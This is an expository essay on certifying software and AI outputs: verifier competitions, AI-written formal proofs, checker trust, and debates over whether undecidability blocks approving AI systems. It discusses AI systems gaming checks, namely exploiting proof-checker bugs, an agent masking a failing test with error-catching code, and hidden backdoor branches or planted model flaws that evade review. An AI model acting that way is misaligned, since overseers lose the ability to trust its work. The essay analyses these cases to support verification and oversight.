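To hide the split, they take a random table, keep its eigenvalues and rotate its leading eigenvectors to line up with the split. Adding the split directly to the table would raise its largest eigenvalue, which is easy to detect. They prove that no low-degree polynomial can solve the detection problem on which their argument rests. The step from these polynomials to all efficient algorithms is a conjecture. The result also covers only efficient ways to compute a limit, so short certificates for limits below 2 might exist even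 if no efficient algorithm can find them.

This also explains why *convex relaxations*, a standard approach to hard optimisation problems, do badly here. Like the eigenvalue method, they enlarge the set of allowed solutions until the problem becomes easy, so they always produce a valid upper limit. This means they also solve the certification problem, which is harder than finding a good split.

Newer work has mostly improved the optimisation side. *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve ∼0.76 SK-model ground state free energy* (2025) reports an algorithm that reaches about 0.76 in practice, equivalent to 1.52 here because physicists count each pair only once. The October 2026 *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that the quantum algorithm QAOA attains the optimum in a suitable limit, and a result about satisfiability thresholds for random formulas. None of its listed theoretical computer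 science results is about refuting random formulas or certifying limits for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not close either gap, because their running times are far from polynomial. Still, the only evidence for both gaps is that certain families of methods fail.

### Neural networks

An image classifier is *robust* at an image if no small change to the image changes its label. An *adversarial input*, a slightly altered image that gets the wrong label, is a short witness that the classifier is not robust there. We can check this witness by running the network once, but proving that no such input exists requires a verifier that covers every allowed change.

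Most networks in this field use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 that outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, so adding these limits gives only 2. The leading verifiers use sloping lines instead of constants:

ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2
ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

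Adding the two gives 1, which proves the claim. In larger networks the lines are often too loose, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases by whether a unit's input is positive. Splitting on k units may produce 2ᵏ cases.

In the worst case, certifying a network is as hard as deciding satisfiability. One set of test problems in VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition, consists of random 3-SAT formulas translated into networks that have a bad input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. These formulas have at most 100 variables, and in 2026 four verifiers solved all 100 problems.

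*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 3,373 problems in the main track, on networks that range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and left 209 unsolved. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created with Claude Code in two months, solved 3,108.

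Another entry, SuperSimple, shows how far basic methods go. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then tries to prove the claim with lines like those above, without splitting the problem into cases.

| Problems | Parameters | Counterexamples: α,β-CROWN / SuperSimple | Proofs: α,β-CROWN / SuperSimple | Left unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 662 / 662 | 418 / 161 | 0 of 1,080 |
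| Detecting malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 29 / 29 | 121 / 120 | 0 of 150 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 33 / 33 | 127 / 0 | 40 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet images | 3.6 million | 38 / 35 | 139 / 0 | 23 of 200 |

SuperSimple found almost every counterexample the winner found, but far fewer proofs on three of the four sets. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may account for part of the difference. On the malware networks, the asymmetry almost disappears.

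The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner proved all 18 claims about the network with 138 million parameters, though some of these claims allowed only a single pixel to change. In the previous year's competition, the same verifier solved only 62.5% of the problems for two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 it proved 189 of the 272 claims about these transformers and an object detector called YOLO, and found no counterexamples to the rest. These shares also depend on how the problems were chosen. The transformer problems exclude images with easily found adversarial inputs and images that a simple method could verify.

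In a larger test, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to certify and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs (5%), and on 14% of the runs for the worst network.

A verifier's claim that no adversarial input exists is also not yet a certificate. In the SAT Competition, a solver must supply a proof of unsatisfiability. VNN-COMP requires a counterexample from a tool that reports a flaw, but accepts "no flaw" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One 2025 problem set consisted of 50 claims with deliberately hidden counterexamples. With tiny rounding differences allowed for, one verifier wrongly approved 12 of them and another 18. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal.

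Rounding can even make a witness doubtful. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated the specification on one computer but not on another. Since 2026 they have run every proposed counterexample with fixed software, and a tool can show that another tool is wrong only with a counterexample that violates the specification exactly.

### Who chooses the instances

A success rate on typical instances is only useful if the next instance comes from a similar source. An *optimiser*, any process that tries many candidates and keeps the ones that score best, may not be such a source. Suppose a search for bugs misses the flaw in only one in a million ordinary flawed programs. If an optimiser generates a billion such programs and keeps those in which the search finds nothing, it will be left with about a thousand programs, all of them flawed. This can happen even if the optimiser doesn't understand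 the search or intend to deceive anyone.

Someone who intends to deceive can construct a hard instance deliberately. They pick a secret input s and compute y = f(s), where f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. They then write a program that works correctly unless its input x satisfies f(x) = y. The secret s is a short witness of the flaw, but a solver would have to reverse f to find it or any other failing input. Because the instance was chosen to be hard, the solver's record on industrial formulas is irrelevant. The hidden splits of Bandeira and colleagues have the same effect, since a test that cannot distinguish the table from a random one will miss them.

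An optimiser cannot get a flawed program past a sound checker that requires a certificate, because soundness covers every instance. Accepting a program because a search ran out of time before finding a flaw is dangerous, since it rewards programs that are hard to analyse. Rejecting every program on which the verifier times out rewards programs that are easy to certify, but these can be less accurate. For example, when Kaulen trained one classifier design to tolerate changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value instead of 2/255, the share of timeouts fell from 6.6% to 1.3%, but the share of unaltered images it classified correctly fell from 84% to 57%.

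## What happens when AI systems supply proofs with their outputs?

A buyer who requires a proof with every program does not have to trust its author, because the buyer can run a checker on the proof and reject the program if the proof fails. For decades few producers could afford to write such proofs, but in 2026 AI systems began writing them for widely used software. The buyer must still check that the proof establishes the right claim.

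### Proof-carrying code

George Necula described this arrangement in 1997 and called it *proof-carrying code*. Suppose an operating system lets strangers install small programs that sort incoming network packets. A badly written program could read other users' data, so the operating system sets a rule, for example that a program may read only the packet itself.

1. The producer writes the program and attaches an invariant to each loop.
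2. A tool goes through the instructions and writes out a formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the rule.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the program.
4. The recipient runs the same tool on the program it received and checks the proof against the resulting formula.

For instance, a program might test that a packet's length n is at least 20 bytes and then read byte 12. The formula for that read is "if n ≥ 20, then 12 < n", which is easy to prove. The producer has to find the invariants and the proof, while the recipient only runs two mechanical procedures. If someone alters the program in transit, the recipient's tool will usually produce a different formula, and the old proof will fail. If the proof still works, the altered program also obeys the rule. Necula's packet filters also ran faster than filters made safe by other methods.

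Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof they produce.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzz test is a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to part of a software library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 of the libraries OSS-Fuzz tests. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company.

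The fuzz tests supplied the specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the general form of the theorems:

for every input s smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally on s.

A program that exits normally has had no crashes, memory errors or failed assertions. An *assertion* is a line that stops the program if some condition is false. Claude proved 239 theorems about normal exits in a few weeks, and the small core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

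Fuzzing could never establish these theorems, because it would have to test every input smaller than 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and the proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions has about 600,000. If a line averages 40 characters, that proof takes up 24 MB, which is less than the longest inputs it covers.

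The proof is still very long by human standards, at about 33 lines per machine instruction. The seL4 proof took 11 person-years, but it has only about 19 hand-written lines per line of C, which usually becomes several instructions, and it establishes much more than that the kernel never crashes.

#### Bugs found on the way

If a test program has a bad input, the theorem about it is false and every attempt to prove it will fail. OpenNET reports that Claude used failed proof attempts to find hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, and wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A buffer overflow writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, and attackers can often exploit it.

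Anthropic is publishing the proofs for the programs that needed no changes and the specifications for those that Claude could not prove correct. A failed proof attempt does not show whether a program is flawed or only hard to verify. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the theorem applies only to the repaired version, so it does not protect anyone still running the old one.

#### What the theorems leave out

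The theorems cover only code that the 239 tests can reach. They also apply only to a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a program that runs as a single thread. The model leaves out faulty hardware and code that a program loads from shared libraries when it starts. Anthropic points out that most people run these libraries on other processors and with shared libraries.

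A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Suppose a test passes a file to a parser and ignores the result. A parser that reported every file as empty would satisfy the theorem based on that test. A test is much more demanding if it compresses a string, decompresses it and checks that the result equals the original. So the strength of each theorem depends on how much the author of its test chose to check.

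Claude also proved some stronger claims, including that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how the standard one, CPython, behaves. The project then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. They agreed on 99.95%, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases. This tested whether the formal description matches the Python that people use, which the proof could not establish.

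### Other processors and stronger claims

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published eight days after Anthropic's announcement, presents a Lean proof about a program for x86 processors, which most PCs use. The program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, while Anthropic's test programs used musl, a simpler library.

The proof is much harder for glibc on x86 than for musl on RISC-V, because glibc runs around ten times as many different instructions before a plain C program reaches its own first line. For example, musl's function for comparing two strings has 14 instructions, four of them branches. The version glibc uses on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because it is optimised for speed.

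Zellic's theorem covers every run of the program, but it guarantees a specified ending only for runs that reach the program's own code. Other runs may crash during glibc's start-up, although the theorem restricts what the program may have written by then. The proof also assumes one particular processor model, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside. Leip calls the release a research preview. The release is evidence that such proofs are possible on x86, but not yet that they are possible for hundreds of libraries.

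*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) applied the approach to secrecy. Google DeepMind's agents proved properties of libsignal, the library that implements the messaging app Signal's encryption protocol, from its machine code for AArch64 processors. One property is *forward secrecy*, which means somebody who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. A fuzz test could not serve as the specification, because leaking a key does not make a program crash. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and other agents searched for proofs on their own.

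The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that somebody has to trust. A reviewer can therefore skip 99.6% of the text. But the remaining 26,000 lines are about three times the length of the seL4 kernel's code, so they could easily contain mistakes.

### OpenAI's 372 mathematical results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The release included Lean versions of many of the proofs, and OpenAI promised to add more.

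The other manuscripts are ordinary mathematical prose, which somebody has to read. OpenAI warns in its introduction that results without a formal proof may contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Within a day of their release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*).

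Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) had been withdrawn after one day, but others may also contain errors. A referee who read one manuscript each working day would need about three years to read them all. With a Lean proof, the referee only has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem. If a small counterexample refutes a conjecture, readers may not need Lean, since they can check the example directly.

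### What the recipient still has to trust

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) says he trusts a bug report more than an announcement that a system has been verified. People can inspect a bug report. Nobody needs to inspect a checked proof, but people do need to inspect the definitions in the theorem, the model of the machine and the checker. Because the theorem covers every case, a mistake in any of these can make the theorem worthless. Keles therefore wants people to say which properties of the software have been proved instead of calling it "formally verified".

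The list of trusted parts can be long. For one Lean verification involving RISC-V programs, the Ethereum Foundation lists the official processor description, the tools that translate this description and the code into Lean, the theorem statements, any axioms they use, and any later processing of the translated code.

#### The statement

*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, illustrates its method with a test that sorts a list and checks that no entry of the result is larger than the next one. A function that always returns an empty list passes this test on every input, and one could easily prove that it does. To rule out that function, the specification must also say that the result contains the same entries as the original list. This gap is easy to notice because everyone knows what sorting means, but it is much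 harder to notice a gap in 26,000 lines about cryptography.

Software can pass every proof and still contain serious flaws. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tobias Philipp supervised a coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic. Philipp wrote none of the code. The agent used SPARK, a language designed for verification, and an automatic prover confirmed all 49,280 formulas generated from the code. Supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying the software by hand would have, but the proofs missed several critical defects. The prover shows that the code cannot fail in certain standard ways and that it satisfies the conditions written into it, so the prover cannot detect a missing condition.

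Specialists compared the formal statements with the intended ones for the Riemann hypothesis and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But those statements were short and many people wanted to read them, which will not be true of most software specifications.

#### The model

A proof about a program assumes that whatever runs the program behaves as modeled. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test of a program that had been proved correct in Lean. In 105 million runs, the test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs outside what the proofs cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program relies on.

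The proof held, and the flaws were in its assumptions. Proving claims about machine code, as Anthropic, Zellic and Google DeepMind did, removes one of these assumptions, that the compiler is correct, but the theorem still depends on a model of the processor and the operating system.

#### The checker

The core of a proof checker is small, but it still has bugs. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, then called Coq. Some critical bugs let a user prove a false statement.

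A mathematician trying to prove a true theorem is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident. But for an AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts something, exploiting a bug may be the easiest way to finish. Keles observes that people now discuss this possibility whenever a new Lean proof appears. One precaution is a tool called Comparator, which checks that a submission proves exactly the given statement and uses only permitted axioms.

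Another precaution is to run several checkers written by different people. Disagreements between them expose bugs that no single checker would reveal (Lean, 2026), and a false proof would have to exploit a bug in every one. But extra checkers do not help when the formal statement differs from what was intended, because they would all accept a valid proof of it.

### Benchmarks of verified code

In most benchmarks in this field, a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. The largest benchmark of 2025, by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, has 12,504 specifications in three languages.

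| Language | Success rate, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

The problems differ between languages, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Dafny and Verus also have automatic solvers that fill in many small steps, while a model working in Lean has to write out more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny problems, where the program is given and only the proof is missing, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

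Verina, another 2025 benchmark, has 189 tasks in Lean and also tests whether models can write the specification. With one attempt per task, the best general-purpose model wrote a satisfactory specification for about half of them but found a proof for fewer than 5%. Proofs were by far the weakest part in 2025, but the work on the OSS-Fuzz libraries and libsignal shows how quickly this changed.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. In their example, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude formalise one of the company's software kits, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method very good at finding them, but say such a run does not yet show whether the code is correct.

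For some tasks, nobody has to write the specification by hand. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, models translate Rocq code into Lean. A program reads the original code, generates a theorem that every valid translation must satisfy, and uses it to grade the models' translations and proofs. The same idea works whenever new code has to behave like old code. However, a faithful translation will also reproduce any flaws in the old code.

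### When nobody has written a specification

A crash is a flaw in almost any program, so a fuzzer can detect one without information about the program's purpose. *Logic bugs* violate program-specific rules that the developers may never have written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

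A failing input also needs a specification to be a witness of a flaw. Anyone can run the program on the input and see the output, but without a specification, people may disagree about whether the output is wrong. Maaz and colleagues ran into this problem with an agent that inferred rules from the names, comments and documentation in more than 100 popular Python packages, then searched for inputs that broke those rules.

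The agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% valid, but only 32% both valid and worth reporting. They then had a model score all the reports, and 86% of those with the top score were valid. In one run, the agent's test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. The agent noticed this when it reviewed its own work, removed the wrapper and found a bug.

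The researchers sent five reports to the packages' maintainers. One concerned a function in the numerical library NumPy that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. These numbers should always be positive, but a rounding problem sometimes made the function return negative ones. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix, as did the maintainers of two other packages.

Another report was about a function for calculating the date of Easter, which sometimes returned a day that was not a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended. The function can give dates in the older Julian calendar, and a Sunday in that calendar may fall on another weekday when a program reads the date as a modern one. The agent had found a real input that broke a reasonable rule, but the function was not meant to follow that rule.

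## Do the hardness results show that AI outputs cannot be approved?

Theorems such as Rice's rule out a procedure that gives the right verdict on every program, but a reviewer can approve AI outputs without one. Several writers therefore go too far when they conclude from these theorems that nobody can establish that a capable AI system, or something it has produced, is safe.

### Generating and verifying

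People who want to delegate work to AI systems often assume that verifying a solution is easier than producing one. A common objection uses the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. Here verification is harder than generation. According to the objection, people expect the opposite because they are thinking of NP, which by definition contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. A safety claim usually says that something holds for every input, so there is no reason to expect a true one to be easy to check.

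The usual reply is that a customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. The author chooses which program to write, so the customer never has to judge an arbitrary one. An author who knows why the work is correct can also supply the reason with it. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but recognising that a number is the product of exactly two primes may require factoring it. A seller who made the number by multiplying two primes can include them, so the customer doesn't have to factor it.

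Those who raise the objection answer that a dishonest author would look for a program that only seems to stop. Defenders of delegation expect a second AI system to find and report the trick, since a reported flaw is easy to check. This helps with every flaw that somebody finds, but the customer still needs a proof to know that none are left.

### Harm and the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, made a similar argument about harm. Suppose a procedure could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program harms humans. We could then give it the program HaltHarm, which receives another program T and an input I:

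1. Run T on I, isolated from the outside world.
2. Harm humans.

The program HaltHarm harms humans exactly when the Turing machine T halts on input I. A procedure that could decide whether any program harms humans would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible, because such a machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

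But a reviewer can reject HaltHarm for its second line without knowing whether T stops. The program either harms people or runs forever without any effect, so rejecting it gives up no benefit.

Alfonseca and colleagues also consider restricting the machine to programs that formal verification can handle. They reject this because a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation. But a program in such a language can still be easy to analyse. The developers of the seL4 kernel wrote it in C and proved it correct, although people also write C programs that nobody can analyse. To illustrate how hard the problem is in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 five-state Turing machines whose behaviour nobody had settled. The busy beaver collaboration settled all of them three years later.

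Their practical conclusion is milder than the title. They expect that anyone judging whether a machine is harmful will have to accept, at best, an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

The theorems of Gödel and Turing show only that no single method predicts what every program will do on a sufficiently expressive system. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses them to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably, which does not follow. By the same reasoning, a programmable calculator with unlimited memory would be unpredictable whatever program it was running.

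### A change to the refund code

Suppose an AI system submits a change to an online shop's software that allows several partial refunds on one order. The shop's rule is that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. The new code stores the price paid, p, and the total refunded so far, r. When a request for an amount a arrives, the code pays it only if

0 ≤ a ≤ p − r,

and then adds a to r.

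The system can submit this change with a proof or with only a list of passed tests. The proof is the inductive invariant r ≤ p. It holds at the start, when r is 0, and if a ≤ p − r, it still holds after a is added to r, because r + a ≤ p.

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that checks like this become infeasible as AI systems become more capable, because verifying safety is coNP-complete. Yao assumes that a system's architecture can represent every yes-or-no function on some large set of inputs, and counts a system as safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any input. Under these assumptions, some systems the architecture can represent are very hard to verify, unless P = NP. This does not make the shop's refund code hard to verify, since its proof takes two lines.

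*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects more results of this kind. Agarwal showed in 2026 that deciding whether a simple neural network has a given alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard, and that the problem is undecidable for architectures that can run any program. Even simple properties of an idealised transformer, the type of network behind language models, can take exponential memory to verify. Großmann thinks alignment has no general solution, but grants that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

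If the change arrives without a proof, the reviewer has to find one or decide without one. How hard a proof is to find depends on what typical code changes are like, and we can't learn that from completeness results.

### What a reviewer loses by refusing

A reviewer who accepts only changes with valid proofs never has to decide the hard cases. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend this approach for AI systems themselves. They agree that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. But developers can start from components proved to be aligned and combine them using operations that preserve alignment, which gives an infinite set of systems that are aligned by construction.

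Pérez-Acle (2026) writes in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a gatekeeper for programs written by an AI assistant needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may contain or omit any other program. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel works this way, admitting small programs that extend the kernel only if it can prove them safe.

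Every such list leaves out some safe programs. Pérez-Acle constructs one that is about as long as the code of the list's checker. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the checker is sound, no valid certificate exists, because finding one would make the program unsafe. The program therefore searches forever, so it is safe but not on the list.

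A crude rule can exclude useful programs as well as useless ones like this. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "admit only what contains no forbidden operation at all" on every small finite model of a certain type. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

A reviewer who refuses a program can sometimes approve a modified version that does the same thing. If a rule forbids an action that a computer can recognise just before it happens, we can add a guard to any program to block it. If the original program was safe, the guard never blocks anything, so the new program behaves exactly like the old one. The new program is easy to certify, because the proof only has to cover the guard. In the refund code, the test a ≤ p − r is a guard of this kind, and a reviewer who receives an unproved change could insert it. The guard also needs something harmless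 to do instead, such as declining the refund. For an autopilot, stopping would not be harmless.

If the rule is that the program must eventually answer every input, refusing to approve uncertified programs rules out some functions altogether. A sound checker cannot certify a program for every computable function that always has an answer, just as a language that guarantees termination cannot express every program that always stops. A deadline makes the rule checkable, but some programs that would have answered later will fail it.

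For everyday software, the main drawback of refusing unproven changes is that correct ones have to wait until somebody proves them. That wait became much shorter in 2026, when AI systems began to write such proofs themselves.

### One change or every later one

The proof for the refund code covers every refund request customers will ever make, but not the next change the same AI system submits. If the shop lets the system change its software without review, it is relying on all of the system's future outputs.

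Melo and colleagues suggest handling this with a filter. A judge function examines each output together with its input, and the filter replaces every output the judge rejects with a harmless default. This works for any model that always halts, aligned or not. An agent may run forever even if each model call halts, because it calls the model in a loop. Melo and colleagues would therefore build in a limit, such as a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps.

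The shop can likewise set its code repository to reject every change that lacks a valid proof. Every version that goes live then obeys the refund rule, whatever the AI system submits.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that halting does not solve the problem. We can in principle check one fixed finite system exhaustively, but no algorithm can decide whether a safety claim holds for all possible finite hardware configurations, and a system that modifies itself could end up in any of them. Gumbau Mezquita also uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for some safety properties and self-modification rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification preserves the property. The paper concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system eventually stops changing what it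 computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

This conclusion does not follow from the theorem. Let the safety property be "answers every input", and let each modification produce a program that works as follows:

1. Run the old program on input 0.
2. If the result is 0, run forever.
3. Otherwise, run the old program on the actual input and add 1 to its output.

This rule meets the theorem's conditions because it turns the program that always outputs 0 into one that never answers. But if we start with a program that always outputs 1, the next version always outputs 2, the one after that always outputs 3, and so on. This system never stops changing, yet we can easily prove that every version answers every input. The theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, so we can still prove this for some programs.

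Gumbau Mezquita also considers having a second AI system supervise the first, but the supervisor would have to be just as general and would need its own supervisor, and so on. The shop's filter avoids this regress because a proof checker is far simpler than a system that finds proofs. Gumbau Mezquita also points out that if we recertify a system after each modification, the new version is already acting while we check it. The shop avoids this by checking each change before it takes effect. But the filter is useless if the AI system can alter it or reach the live software by another route. Whether it can do so depends on ordinary computer security.

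### Rules that nobody has written down

Code that refuses every refund also satisfies the shop's rule, and so does code that pays the right amount into the wrong account. The shop can add rules against both, but it probably cannot write a formula for whether a customer who says the parcel arrived damaged deserves a refund. Melo and colleagues say defining the judge function is the main practical difficulty with their filter.

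Yao sees a contradiction here, because we use machine learning for tasks whose rules we cannot fully list, but making the result safe would require training examples that only a full list could provide. This argument overlooks the difference between knowing how to do a task and knowing what counts as success. For example, nobody has rules that reliably lead to the proof of a hard theorem, but the theorem may take only one line to state, and a checker can tell whether a proposed proof is valid. Yao's argument is more convincing for tasks in which success is also hard to describe.

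Großmann argues that alignment is generally such a task, because human values conflict and change over time, partly under the influence of AI systems. Some relevant facts may also be unknown. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction for a treatment. All existing knowledge suggests that this is harmless, but an undiscovered pathogen may rely on a closely related interaction, and the work could then help someone cause harm. One reply is that we do not have to agree on values if a fair process chooses the principles that AI systems follow. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says that we would then have to define a fair process.

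These difficulties would remain even if P equalled NP and every tautology had a one-line proof, because they don't depend on the length of proofs. They affect flaws as much as correctness, since a refund to an undeserving customer is a flaw only if somebody has decided who deserves a refund.

### When the producer picks the hard case

The worst case matters if the producer may have chosen an output because its flaw is hard to find. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, none of them chosen to hide a flaw, and about 1.6% performed a forbidden action. Among the longest programs, a test run of eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and a run of 16 steps missed 2.9%. Runs of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

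Pérez-Acle then wrote programs to defeat particular gatekeepers. Each program calculates the gatekeeper's verdict on the program's own text, then performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing otherwise. Of eight gatekeepers, only the one that ran the program for the full time limit gave the correct verdict. The other seven were wrong at every time limit in the experiment. Pérez-Acle proved that, with a time limit of T steps, any gatekeeper that is always right needs roughly T steps for some short program, so it cannot be much faster than running that program under supervision.

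An AI system whose training rewards changes that pass review may produce such cases without malice. Suppose the refund change contains an extra branch that skips the test a ≤ p − r when a scrambled version of the order number equals a certain value. Ordinary tests will almost certainly miss this. If the shop requires a proof, the change fails, because the extra branch can violate the invariant r ≤ p. A reviewer who relies on tests therefore has to consider who wrote the change and why, but a proof makes this unnecessary, at least for the refund rule. A dishonest producer can still exploit anything the rule leaves out.

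Trained models can contain hidden flaws in the same way. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a flaw that no efficient test will detect.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose to require proofs about what AI systems do in the world. Their approach has three parts:

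- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which provides a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Above a certain level of risk or capability, developers would have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in the system's safety, much as builders of critical infrastructure do. Dalrymple and colleagues think this is feasible and that the resulting systems could compete with those that have no guarantees. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had already gone further in 2023, calling provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

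Developers can choose designs that they are able to certify, so Rice's theorem is not a good objection to this programme. Alfonseca and colleagues raised a more practical objection in 2021. They argued that if we want machines to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, we cannot accept the restrictions that formal verification imposes. This is a claim about how much we would lose by refusing uncertified systems, which computability theory does not determine. For software, the loss seems smaller than it did in 2021, because the proofs of 2026 covered existing libraries that nobody had designed for verification.

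Yao rejects the comparison with critical infrastructure, arguing that engineers can certify a safety-critical system because they can list every way it might fail, whereas we use AI where no such list is possible. This is a serious problem for a certificate about the outside world. Processor manuals describe in detail what each machine instruction does, so a proof about machine code has a good model to start from. Nobody has a comparable model of a human body or an economy. In Großmann's protein example, the verifier would approve the work if the world model omitted the unknown pathogen, and the certificate would still be formally valid.

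Großmann adds that certifying each system separately does not certify what they do together. For example, two shops might use pricing systems that both follow the rule "never charge more than 10% above the competitor". Each system can be proven to obey this rule. But if both always charge the maximum, each keeps raising its price to 10% above the other's, and prices rise without limit. A joint specification could forbid this, but someone would have to foresee the interaction and have authority over both shops.
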